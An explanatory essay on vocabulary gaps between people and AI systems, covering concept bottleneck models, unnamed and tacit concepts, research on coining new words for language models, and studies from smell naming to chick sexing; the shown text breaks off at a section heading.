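# Unnamed, tacit and humanly inaccessible concepts in AI systems

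## What is a concept layer, and in what ways can its vocabulary fall short?

A concept layer is a stage inside an AI model where each value represents one concept that people chose and named in advance. The model computes its output from these values. For example, a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays can first estimate how far the joint space has narrowed and how large the bone spurs are, then compute a grade from those estimates alone. A doctor can read the estimates and overrule any that look wrong. How well this works depends on the list of concepts. The layer has a vocabulary gap when the list lacks a distinction that the model uses or the task needs.

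A concept, in this sense, is a distinction that helps with a task and carries over to new cases. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of a chess program, similarly defines a concept as "a unit of knowledge". It gives the example of a beak. Anyone who understands what a beak is can use that knowledge to identify birds.

### From raw numbers to named findings

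Most current AI models are neural networks. A network receives its input as numbers (for an X-ray, the brightness of each pixel) and passes them through a series of layers, each of which combines the previous layer's numbers into a new set. The numbers in the middle layers, called activations, are the network's internal representation of the input. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match known answers. Nobody assigns meanings to the activations, and what they encode is a by-product of this training.

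Some of a network's internal activity corresponds to recognisable things. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses "representation" only for a pattern of activations that corresponds appropriately to some feature of the input. A single activation rarely matches a single feature, so researchers usually look for a concept in a weighted mixture of many activations. Schut and colleagues call it a strong assumption that concepts are encoded this way, but say a surprising amount of evidence supports it. They accept that the approach may miss concepts a network encodes differently.

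One can search a trained network for familiar concepts or build them in from the start. Systems from 2009 built them in, recognising faces and animals through named attributes, until ordinary networks overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have exactly one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept.

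Write x for the X-ray, c for the list of concept values and y for the grade. The model then consists of two functions in a row:

c = g(x), then y = f(c).

The first function, g, is a large image network. The second, f, is small and receives only the concept values, which is why the design is called a bottleneck. For the knee task, Koh and colleagues used 36,369 data points in which radiologists had recorded the overall severity grade and ten separate findings. The model's vocabulary is limited to these ten findings, which include joint space narrowing, bone spurs and calcification.

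Training needs labels for the concepts as well as for the answer. In the version that trains both functions together, the quantity to minimise, summed over all training images, is

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j),

where L_Y measures the error in the grade, L_C measures the error in each finding j, and λ sets how much the findings count. With λ near zero the concept labels have no influence and the result is an ordinary network with a narrow middle. One can also train the two functions separately, f on the radiologists' recorded findings and g on the images. Once training is over, the model needs no more labels: it estimates the findings in a new X-ray by itself.

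The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy in grading knees. On a scale from 0 to 3, the jointly trained model had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.418, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. Radiologists use these findings to assign the grade, so a list of them was bound to contain most of what the task needs. The list might not contain most of what is needed to predict an outcome that no checklist defines, such as whether the patient will need a new knee within ten years.

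Koh and colleagues also tried a harder task, telling 200 bird species apart by 112 named attributes such as wing colour. The best concept bottleneck model got 19.9% of photographs wrong, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* that the 112 attributes, when correct, determine the species perfectly. The extra errors must therefore come mostly from misreading the attributes in the photographs, rather than from a gap in the vocabulary.

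### Correcting a concept by hand

The main attraction of the design is intervention, in which a person sets the value of a concept by hand and f recomputes the output. Suppose the model's value for bone spurs is high because of an artefact in the image. A radiologist who notices this can set the value to zero and immediately see how the grade changes, without retraining the model. Intervention changes the value inside the model, so it does not show whether removing an actual bone spur would help the patient.

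Koh and colleagues tested the idea by simulation, replacing the model's estimates with the findings on record. Correcting two of the ten estimates cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a model they trained with a very small λ, the estimates no longer corresponded closely to the findings they were supposed to represent, and replacing them with the correct findings made the grades slightly worse.

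Unlike a person, a simulated corrector never overlooks an error or gets bored. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested the design with 705 people in two experiments. One group worked unaided, a second saw only the model's answer, a third saw the answer and six concepts, and a fourth could also change the concepts. Everyone judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them.

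| Share of items people classified correctly | Unaided | Answer only | Answer and concepts | Concepts they could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails: fraudulent or legitimate | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Photographs: which of two sparrow species | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

In the email experiment, people did better with any help from the model than with none, and adding concepts made no significant overall difference. In the sparrow experiment, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Among those who did, accuracy on the sparrows rose to 86%, just significantly above the answer-only group. They may have been more motivated, although leaving out the people who never changed a concept didn't change the result in the email experiment.

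Bogani and colleagues think the kind of concept matters. A striped chest or a white throat is visible in the photograph, whereas an email's "operational tone" is a matter of opinion. The two experiments also differed in how familiar the task was, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from the concepts. Still, the result fits the purpose of a concept layer, because people can correct a value only if they can tell when it is wrong.

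### When the list is too short

The design assumes that once the concept values are known, the image provides no further information about the answer. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) write this as y ⊥ x | c in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on such models. Marcou and colleagues use the term "concept incompleteness" for lists that fail this condition. The information missing from the list is then either unused or reaches the output unlabelled, through leakage (a named value that carries information about something else) or a residual channel (a path around the named concepts).

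*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a missing concept with a thought experiment. A "flatworlder" navigates the Earth by two trusted concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. Then the traveller dives into the ocean and gets closer to both at once. The two concepts now contradict each other, and the traveller can't explain why without the concept of depth.

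Depth is an ordinary word, and many vocabulary gaps involve equally ordinary concepts. Designers forget a concept, or they know it well but cannot afford to have experts label thousands of images for it. Such gaps can be fixed by adding the concept and paying for the labels. In larger models, it is harder to keep track of which gaps are ordinary. Guide Labs' language model *Steerling-8B* has a concept layer with about 33,000 concepts that people supplied, about 100,000 more that the model learned on its own, and a residual for whatever remains. Some of the learned concepts may be everyday notions that nobody listed, while others may be distinctions that people have no word for.

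### What machines represent and what people represent

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind and one of Koh's co-authors, drew a diagram that is now commonly used to discuss such cases. Its two overlapping circles show what machines represent (M) and what humans represent (H). The overlap, M ∩ H, contains the concepts they share. H − M contains human concepts that machines lack, and M − H contains machine-only concepts, which a system has but people do not yet have.

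Kim presented this picture in an invited talk at a machine-learning conference in 2022, using an example recorded in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022). In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a match of the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game baffled the commentators and turned the game. Kim placed that move in M − H. In a later talk, *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023), Kim explained that people can perhaps account for the move in hindsight, with pages of detail, but do not know how to generalise it. Generalising matters here because a concept is defined as something that carries over to new cases.

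*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines a machine concept as any property whose value is some function of the machine, which includes "neuron 1383 fires" as well as chess strategies. Under this broad definition, M − H is enormous and mostly uninteresting. Requiring that a concept help with a task makes it much smaller. Superhuman performance doesn't prove that M − H contains any such concepts, because a machine may win through computing power alone. Schut and colleagues list computing power as one source of superhuman ability, along with new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge and knowledge that people do not have.

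In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that even concepts people and machines seem to share, such as whether a text is positive or negative in tone, would differ on closer inspection.

The boundary of H is also unclear. Kim's 2023 talk introduces the circles as vocabularies and the concepts they can describe, while Schut and colleagues treat them as what people and machines know. A radiologist's ability to tell a bad knee at a glance, without being able to explain how, belongs to H only on the second reading. Kim's own example of a hard-to-translate concept is the Korean *jeong*, an affection between liking and love that is never romantic and grows only with time. It belongs to H for Koreans but was not in the vocabulary of most of the audience.

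So the picture doesn't show why a given concept lies outside H, or what it would take to bring it in. Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide the region into machine concepts that people could come to understand with effort, translation or good explanations, and "alien concepts" that people could never understand. The first group includes both concepts that lack a name and concepts that resist description, which call for different treatment.

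### Three reasons for a gap

An **unnamed concept** is one that people can grasp and describe but have no established word for. Before anyone coined "doomscrolling", many people knew the habit of reading bad news on a phone late into the night and could explain it in a sentence.

A **tacit concept** is one that trained people apply reliably but cannot convey adequately in words. For example, most people recognise a close friend's voice on the telephone after one "hello", but hardly anyone could describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out.

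An **inaccessible structure** is a regularity that a system uses and that people can neither learn to apply nor understand from a description, within stated limits of time and tools. An everyday comparison is a bloodhound that follows one person's hours-old scent through a busy street. No amount of practice or explanation enables its handler to do the same by nose. A laboratory with instruments might do better, so the definition has to state the limits. It is an open question whether AI systems contain anything that would remain inaccessible to people with good tools and plenty of time.

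All three could occur in the same model. Suppose a network that uses the whole X-ray predicts knee replacements better than the ten findings can, even when radiologists have recorded those findings correctly. Then something else in the image is informative. It might be a texture in the bone that radiologists have no term for but would see at once if someone pointed to it. It might be whatever experienced radiologists already respond to when a knee looks bad to them. Or it might be a relation among brightness values that no radiologist learns to spot from any number of examples, and that no description makes intelligible. The accuracy figures and the concept layer, with its ten findings, could be identical in each case.

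This leaves the empirical question of which of these kinds of gap the evidence from strong chess, image and mathematics systems shows, and the practical question of what each kind means for a concept layer whose vocabulary people choose. There is already some evidence that people can learn part of M − H, since Schut and colleagues report that four chess grandmasters learned from a program's concepts.

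## What is an unnamed concept, and what does naming it change?

An unnamed concept is one that people can already grasp and describe but have no word for. It is easy to confuse a missing word with a missing concept. An unnamed concept looks like the easiest kind of gap to close, because someone only has to coin a word, though it isn't obvious how much a new word helps once people have it.

### Missing words and missing concepts

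Linguists speak of a lexical gap when a language has no single word for something its speakers can still express. For example, German has the word *übermorgen*, while English speakers say "the day after tomorrow" and can plan for that day without difficulty.

Hypocognition is more serious because people lack the concept itself. The anthropologist Robert Levy introduced the term to behavioural science after research in Tahiti. According to the essay *Hypocognition: Missing the Words*, Levy reported in 1973 that Tahitians who lost a loved one fell sick and sensed that something was strange, but could not put their grief into words because they had no concept of it. This is an outsider's interpretation, and the Tahitians may have had a concept of the same state but classed it as an illness.

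In *Hypocognition*, the psychologists Wu and Dunning (2018) extended the term "hypocognition" to anything a person has no concept for. One of their examples, in Scientific American's *Unknown Unknowns*, is the Japanese emotion *amae*. A husband rudely demands that his wife cook for him, and he feels loved because she indulges him. *Amae* is an unnamed concept for English speakers because English has no word for the feeling, though a reader can understand it after one sentence.

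The essay *Unknown Unknowns* also describes how Frederic Tudor shipped ice from Massachusetts to Martinique in 1806 and could not sell it. The islanders had never seen ice or tasted a cold drink. A word for ice would probably not have saved Tudor's investment, but free cold drinks might have, because some things can be understood only through experience, however well they are described.

### Naming smells in Jahai and English

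Smell long seemed to be something that people in general could not put into words. In 1916 the physiologist Hans Henning wrote that anyone can abstract the white that jasmine, camphor and milk have in common, but nobody can abstract a common smell in the same way. Later experiments seemed to support this view, since people correctly named only about half of familiar smells such as coffee and peanut butter. Most of this evidence came from speakers of English and related languages.

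In *Odors are expressible in language*, Majid and Burenhult (2014) tested speakers of Jahai, a language spoken by hunter-gatherers in the rainforests along the Malaysia-Thailand border. Jahai has more than a dozen verbs for smells. Like "red" for colours, they describe a quality without referring to a particular source. One verb covers the smells of petrol, smoke, bat droppings and wild ginger root.

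Ten Jahai men and ten American men of similar age named 80 colour chips and 12 smells, which they released by scratching a card. For each item, Majid and Burenhult measured agreement as

D = Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1),

where n is the number of responses that used a particular name and N is the number of all responses. D is the chance that two responses picked at random match. It is 1 if everyone uses the same name and 0 if everyone uses a different one.

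The Americans agreed with each other far less about smells than about colours, while the Jahai agreed about equally on both. This was partly because the Jahai agreed less than the Americans about colours, but they also agreed more about smells. American descriptions averaged 66 letters for a smell and 14 for a colour, while Jahai descriptions averaged under five for either. The Jahai used abstract terms for smells 99% of the time, whereas the Americans mostly named a source. One American, smelling cinnamon, complained that they couldn't get the word and settled on "Big Red gum".

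The result is more striking because the smells came from an American test and were familiar to the Americans but not to the Jahai. The sample was small, but the British Psychological Society reports that Wnuk and Majid found another elaborate smell vocabulary among the Maniq. Vocabulary may not fully explain the result, because the Jahai also pay attention to smells in daily life. For example, they consider some animals dangerous to handle because the smell attracts tigers. Majid and Burenhult did not try to teach the Jahai words to the Americans, so it is unclear how quickly an adult could learn to use them. Still, the difficulty of describing smells, supposedly a human limit, was specific to particular languages and ways of life. Similarly, if radiologists or chess players cannot describe something a model detects, that is weak evidence that nobody could.

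### Do labels help people learn a category?

*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) describes words as ready-made abstractions that are much easier to learn than to reinvent. Few people could invent number words, but children learn them readily. People without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even when they live among people who count. If this is right, a name might help someone learn a new category even when the name provides no extra information.

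Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland tested this in 2007 with 16 pictures of aliens. Half had flatter bases and a subtle ridge on the head, and half had rounder bases and smoother heads. Participants had to learn which kind to approach and which to avoid. After each choice, a bell or buzzer signaled whether they were right. Some participants then saw or heard a nonsense name for the alien, "leebish" or "grecious". Because the name came after the feedback, it gave them only information they could already work out.

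In the second of their two experiments, 75 students in four groups each went through nine rounds of 16 trials. One group saw written names, another heard spoken names, and a third had no extra cue. In the fourth, the alien moved up or down to show where it "lived", which gave the same information as a name without using language. The two groups with names learned faster than the other two, with a medium-sized effect (partial eta-squared of 0.07).

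Kaicher (2025), in *Replication of 'Language is not Just for Talking'*, repeated this experiment online with 76 adults and found no such difference in learning speed. People who heard names averaged 4.6 percentage points more correct answers than those with no cue, and people who read names averaged 3.9 points fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Kaicher suggests that the online setting may have mattered, since accuracy was lower overall than in the original. The statistical test was also weak because it treated each person's nine scores as if they came from nine different people, so large differences between individuals could hide a difference in learning speed.

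Other experiments support the original finding. Althaus, in *When do labels facilitate category learning in adults?*, taught 128 people to sort striped patterns and found that people improved faster with spoken labels, however hard the categories were to separate. Scott, Foley and Bozic (2025), in *Labelling and iconicity facilitate visual categorisation and discrimination*, showed 100 people a different alien on every trial so that nobody could rely on memorising the pictures. Labels improved learning, and labels whose sound suited the alien's shape improved it more. Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan found that people who had heard redundant labels for new shapes agreed more on how to sort them.

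A label probably helps somewhat, though not in every setting. In the training experiments, it always came with many examples and immediate feedback. None of the experiments suggests that people would learn a machine's concept from its name alone.

### Two patterns that mathematicians named

Mathematics has clear cases of people defining and naming something after machine learning drew their attention to it. One involves knots, which mathematicians define as closed loops in space. A knot has a signature, a whole number computed from its topology. For many knots, the space around the knot also has a natural "hyperbolic" geometry, with its own lengths and volumes. Researchers at DeepMind, working with mathematicians, trained a neural network to predict the signature from a list of geometric measurements. Its predictions were accurate enough to suggest a previously unknown connection between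 the signature and the geometry. The researchers then estimated how much each measurement affected the prediction. The three with the largest effects all described the cusp, the region immediately around the knot.

Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, combined these measurements into a single number, the natural slope. Picture the cusp's surface as a tube around the knot, with a loop drawn around the tube. A straight path that leaves the loop at right angles travels along the tube and eventually meets the loop again. The natural slope records how far the path has twisted around the tube on the way, counted in turns, and it need not be a whole number. Davies and colleagues proved that

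|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³,

where σ is the signature of the knot K, vol is the volume of the space around it, inj is its injectivity radius (a measure of how narrow that space gets) and c is a constant. Twice the signature is therefore close to the natural slope unless the volume is large or the space is very narrow somewhere.

The network provided evidence that a connection existed and narrowed down where to look for it. People found the formula, defined the quantity and proved the theorem. Davies and colleagues point out that others had already defined similar quantities, so the link to the signature was more novel than the quantity itself.

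The other case concerns elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² + y = x³ − x. Number theorists count a curve's solutions "modulo" a prime number p, meaning the pairs of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for which both sides leave the same remainder when divided by p. One would expect about p solutions. Modulo 11, this curve has 16, a discrepancy of −5. The general formula is

a_p = p + 1 − #E_p,

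where #E_p is the number of solutions plus one extra "at infinity". Curves also have a rank, which is 0 if the equation has finitely many solutions in fractions and positive if it has infinitely many. No known algorithm finds the rank of every curve.

Machine-learning programs turned out to be surprisingly good at predicting the rank from a list of discrepancies, as Kumar (2026) recounts in *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height*. This led Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov to examine how the discrepancies differ between ranks. In work they first posted in 2022, they took a set S of curves with similar rank and complexity and computed the average discrepancy at each prime:

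m(p) = (1/|S|) · Σ a_p(E), summed over all curves E in S.

The average values of a_p swing above and below zero in waves as p increases, and the waves for rank 0 and rank 1 are roughly mirror images. Mathematicians had instead expected curves of higher rank to have more solutions, and so lower values of a_p. One of the discoverers' plots used 4,328 curves of rank 0 and 5,194 of rank 1. *Unveiling Arithmetic Statistics of Congruent Number Elliptic Curves* (2025) explains that the discoverers called the pattern "murmurations" because the graphs resemble flocks of starlings.

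Experts had compiled and analysed databases of these curves for years without noticing the waves. In *Murmurations*, He, Lee and colleagues (2026) attribute the key step to their own choice of how to represent the data and what to average, so the machine played a smaller part than the experts' oversight might suggest. Tools for inspecting trained networks can also detect murmurations, but Mestre–Nagao sums, which number theorists already knew were related to rank, dominate the signal.

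The name gave other mathematicians a way to refer to the pattern, and they soon found murmurations in other families of mathematical objects. In *Murmurations and ratios conjectures*, Cowan (2024) wrote that nobody yet had even a rough prediction for the original waves. By November 2026, Kumar could describe a conjectured formula for a closely related average over elliptic curves, along with several partial results. Kumar's paper adds another partial result, and Kumar states in it that the paper was written without AI.

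This progress came mostly from the definitions, since anyone with the formula could have studied the natural slope under the name "quantity 17". Both concepts were unnamed in the strict sense, since mathematicians could describe them in terms they already had. They are less clearly machine-only concepts, because neither case shows that the network computed the quantity people later named. For murmurations, the network's signal came mostly from something number theorists already knew.

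### New words for language models

Hewitt and colleagues' 2025 position paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, proposes coining words for communication between people and models. Some would teach a model a human concept, and others would let people refer to a concept the model already has. A good word is general enough to reuse, specific enough to be informative, and able to combine with the rest of the language.

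A new word could also keep people from assuming that a machine's concept matches the familiar human one. When researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a label like "sentiment_M", with M for machine.

Their method uses the way a language model reads text. The model first converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues add a new word w to the vocabulary with its own embedding, E_w, and put the word into ordinary prompts. Each training example has a prompt x containing w, a preferred response y_c and a rejected response y_r. Training then looks for

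the E_w that minimises the average of L(x, y_c, y_r),

where the loss L gets smaller as the model comes to favour the preferred response. Every other number in the model stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt does not contain the new word.

In one experiment, researchers prompted Google's Gemma model to "ensure" that its response fell within a length range, such as 600 to 1,000 words, and it never did. When they replaced "ensure" with a new word they had trained, many more responses fell within the range.

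Another new word stood for diversity. The researchers trained it on a series of answers that a stronger model gave to the same question, each deliberately different from the ones before. They tested it by having Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of finding the right number within ten attempts. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 attempts gave it only about a 20% chance. With the word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more and its chance of success rose sharply.

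Both of these words taught the model something people already understood. In a third experiment, Hewitt and colleagues tried the reverse, with a word for what Gemma itself rates as a good response. They trained the word on pairs of Gemma's answers, one that Gemma had scored high and one it had scored low. When they used the new word to ask for "extremely good" responses, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. People reading the two sets could learn, for example, that Gemma often gives its lowest scores to refusals. That is a modest discovery compared with the chess concepts that grandmasters learned.

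### Asking a model what a word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple behaviours in a small version of Gemma, with 2,100 examples for each. They then asked the model what the words meant, although it had never seen a definition. Gemma's description of the word that produced incorrect answers included "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

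A model can easily make up such a description. To check, the researchers replaced the new word in a prompt with the description and measured whether the behaviour still appeared. They tested single-word synonyms from Gemma and paragraph-long descriptions that another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. In the table, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% is the level in the training examples.

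| Behaviour | New word | Paragraph | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for single words that affect a model's answers in a similar way to another word, although people would see little connection between the two. In an informal trial, they asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word that produced single-sentence answers. Gemma falsely said the original word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and included "lack" in its list. When they asked Gemma to "give me a lack answer", the average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. "Lack" also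 shortened answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

An odd word in a prompt does not always have this effect. Gemma also suggested "record" for single-sentence answers, and it left the length unchanged. But many of the strange suggestions have a simpler explanation. Each new word started with the embedding of an ordinary word, either "accurate" or "single", and probably kept some of that word's meaning after training changed the embedding. The synonyms for the short-answer word included "exact" and "precise", and those for the flattery word included "unique" and "uncommon".

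The word "lack" makes the model brief, and brevity is a concept people already have. Only the English word's effect on the model is unfamiliar. A label can therefore work reliably inside a model and still mislead the people who read it, which matters for any concept layer that discovers its concepts first and names them afterwards.

### Is a long enough description just as good?

People often extend their knowledge without inventing a term, by combining things they already know into a longer description. In the position paper, Hewitt and colleagues accept that it may be possible to describe any concept this way, but they argue that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. Someone who had to describe a house every time could not easily talk about houseboats and courthouses.

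Much of the objection still holds, because this reply defends new words only as a convenience. The results in the table also support the objection, since for most behaviours a paragraph worked about as well as the new word. That may be because the behaviours were easy to describe. For instance, the researchers produced the training examples for short answers with the instruction "Be as concise as possible".

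The smell experiment suggests the opposite. The Americans' descriptions were many times longer than those of the Jahai, but the Americans agreed less with one another. However, they were improvising and might have done better with time to prepare.

One concept in the follow-up study is harder to put into useful words. It is a response to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it assigns to a given reference response. This definition is exact, but it gives a writer almost no idea how to produce such a response. Prompts containing a trained word for the concept succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts containing five examples instead. For short answers, the examples did better, with 92% against 74%. The researchers did not compare the word with a long description, so the experiment doesn't show whether a description would work as well.

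The trained word also does not explain what makes a response probable. It is a list of numbers that people can use in a prompt without knowing what it means. The position paper acknowledges that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

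## What do experts know that they cannot put into words?

People understand tacit concepts but lack the words for them. When an expert can't explain a judgement, it is hard to tell whether no description would work or whether nobody has tried very hard to find one.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with cycling and swimming. Cyclists keep their balance without being able to say how, and can go on riding while believing a completely wrong explanation. People also recognise a friend's face at a glance, though almost any description they could give of it would fit millions of strangers. The British police of the time assembled a suspect's likeness from 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, and still used the result only as one clue among others.

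In Polanyi's explanation, people attend to a face as a whole and rely on its features without focusing on them. The features stop working as clues when someone examines them one by one. Similarly, anyone who repeats the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound will notice the meaning fade. Someone who learns the separate parts of a skill still has to discover how to coordinate them.

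It may still be possible to find the clues. Polanyi discusses experiments in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People came to expect the shock at the right moments, but named the wrong syllables when asked which ones came before it. The right syllables were easy to see once someone had identified them.

In a later book, Polanyi put the idea as a slogan, "we can know more than we can tell". Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, points out that this could mean people cannot tell at a particular moment or that they never can. If they cannot tell yet, someone may still find a definition.

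### Secrets, bodies and groups

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds by why it goes unstated. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge consists of things the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life.

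Collins came to the subject by studying laboratories in the 1970s that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. Thornton recounts that no scientist managed it from written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had talked to someone with relevant experience. A particular lead had to be short, for example. Early builders did not necessarily know this, but they got it right by copying lasers that worked. Thornton doubts that this counts as knowledge, since nobody was paying attention to the lead's length. It would not count as a tacit concept either, because builders who were unaware of the requirement could not have applied it to a new design.

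Much of what the laser builders learned from each other was relational tacit knowledge. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to reviewers, describes such knowledge as tacit "for no deep reason". The people who have it may be keeping it secret, or may not realize that someone else needs to be told. They can easily make it explicit, at least a bit at a time. But to the learner it feels just like the other kinds of tacit knowledge, because the only way to get it is to spend time with someone who has it.

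Relational knowledge is therefore similar to an unnamed concept. Both lack an adequate description only because nobody has had a reason to give one. A concept is tacit in the stricter sense only if people still cannot describe it adequately after making a real effort.

Somatic knowledge raises a different difficulty, which is that a description can be correct and still be useless to a learner. Polanyi gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle:

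r ∝ v² / α,

where α is the angle at which the bicycle is tipping, v is its speed and r is the radius of the curve that the rider should steer. Nobody can ride by working this out, though a robot with fast enough reactions might. Collins concludes that this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". Thornton objects that a robot's success makes no difference to how a human cyclist knows what to do. For teaching people, Thornton's objection is the one that counts. The formula describes the task, but it does not put the skill into words that a beginner could apply.

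Collins thinks only collective knowledge will remain unexplainable for the foreseeable future. In the book's example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but how much a loaf may vary and still be acceptable depends on the society that eats it. Most real skills combine all three kinds of knowledge, so the question about an expert's judgement is how much of it belongs to each.

### Shades that people see but cannot remember

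The philosopher Diana Raffman argues that limits on memory might keep people from putting some perceptual knowledge into words. Two paint chips can look clearly different side by side, although people cannot tell whether they differ when they see one after the other. English has eleven basic colour words for the roughly ten million colours people can tell apart, according to figures cited in *Color-consciousness conceptualism* (Mandik, 2011), but this mismatch proves little by itself because people can combine words, as in "more orange than blood-red".

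Mandik sets out the argument in steps. The two shades produce distinct experiences. To have a concept of a shade, a person must be able to remember it at least briefly. After a short delay, people do not remember these shades well enough to tell them apart. They must therefore experience shades for which they have no concept. Inventing a name for one of them would not help, because nobody could tell when to use it again.

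Raffman first argued that music listeners hear more than they can put into words. A chromatic scale has twelve notes, but listeners at a live performance hear many finer differences, such as a note that is very slightly flat. According to *The Ineffability of Musical Content* (Bátori, 2017), Raffman holds that people can point out such a nuance while it sounds but cannot remember it well enough to report it later.

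Experiments on colour memory are consistent with this. In the kind of test Bae, Olkkonen and colleagues describe, people memorise the hues of a few circles or squares and estimate them after a short delay. Neuroscience News' *Why It's Hard To Remember Colors* reports that people's memories shift from the shades they saw towards the "best" examples of a few basic colours, so someone who saw a greenish blue may remember it as blue.

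Mandik rejects the first step of Raffman's argument. Surroundings affect how a colour looks, so a chip may look different next to its neighbour than it does alone. Seen one at a time, both chips may look light blue, in which case there is no finer experience that our concepts fail to capture. Bátori objects that memory can improve. Music students spend years learning to recognise chords that untrained listeners cannot identify, and they could in principle learn a finer system if it were worth the trouble. This shows that training can extend the limit, but Bátori offers no evidence that it could extend it to the finest differences people can hear.

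A shade that people cannot recognise again is not a tacit concept, because they cannot apply it to new cases, but it could contribute to one. For example, a radiologist comparing two patches of an X-ray might rely on a difference in grey too slight to remember, and later be able to report the diagnosis but not what prompted it.

### One minute of instruction on day-old chicks

Chick sexing is a standard example of a skill that experts cannot explain. Egg producers want to separate females from males on the day they hatch, before spending money on feed. Professional sexers open the chick's vent, look at it for about half a second and sort up to 1,000 birds an hour with more than 98% accuracy. Horsey notes that sexers often claim to have no idea how they decide (*The art of chicken sexing*, 2002).

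Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. They asked him to circle the important region in each of 18 photographs. He circled a bump the size of a pinhead, which sexers call the bead. Comparing the circled regions, the researchers saw that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or pointed in females. They sketched the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that this was the difference.

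They then showed the 18 photographs to 36 students and faculty members who knew nothing about chicks. Half of them spent about a minute reading a single sheet on how to find the bead and how its shape differs by sex. A male's looks round like a ball or a watermelon, and a female's looks flat or like an upside-down pine tree. Everyone then judged the photographs again in a new order. Five professionals with an average of 24 years' experience judged the same set.

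| Correct answers | Each photograph counts equally | Common types count for more |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Novices who tried twice without the sheet got slightly worse, from 59.0% to 54.1%, so practice does not explain the improvement. Instruction also changed which photographs novices got wrong. The correlation between their accuracy and the professionals' on individual photographs rose from 0.21 to 0.82, higher than the 0.57 correlation between two random halves of the professional group. This suggests that the sheet described something the professionals were using.

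The novices had not become better chick sexers than the professionals. The photographs came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types, and their poor quality made at least one hollow bead look like a bulge. A sexer with a live bird can also squeeze the bead gently and watch it change shape. Biederman and Shiffrar think it highly unlikely that their novices could match professionals in a hatchery, where the job also requires skilled hands.

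Still, the study is a strong reason not to call a skill inexpressible just because experts cannot explain it. Some sexers had already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results. In Collins's terms, much of their visual knowledge was relational, and outsiders put it into words in a single study of the experts' judgements.

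A short rule covers most chicks, but people may have to learn the rare types from examples. Sexers estimated that they reached 95% accuracy after about 2.4 months but needed an average of 3.3 years to reach their best, which was above 99%. They spent much of the extra time learning unusual birds that the rule does not cover. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of these birds would speed up the learning.

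### Measuring what written criteria miss

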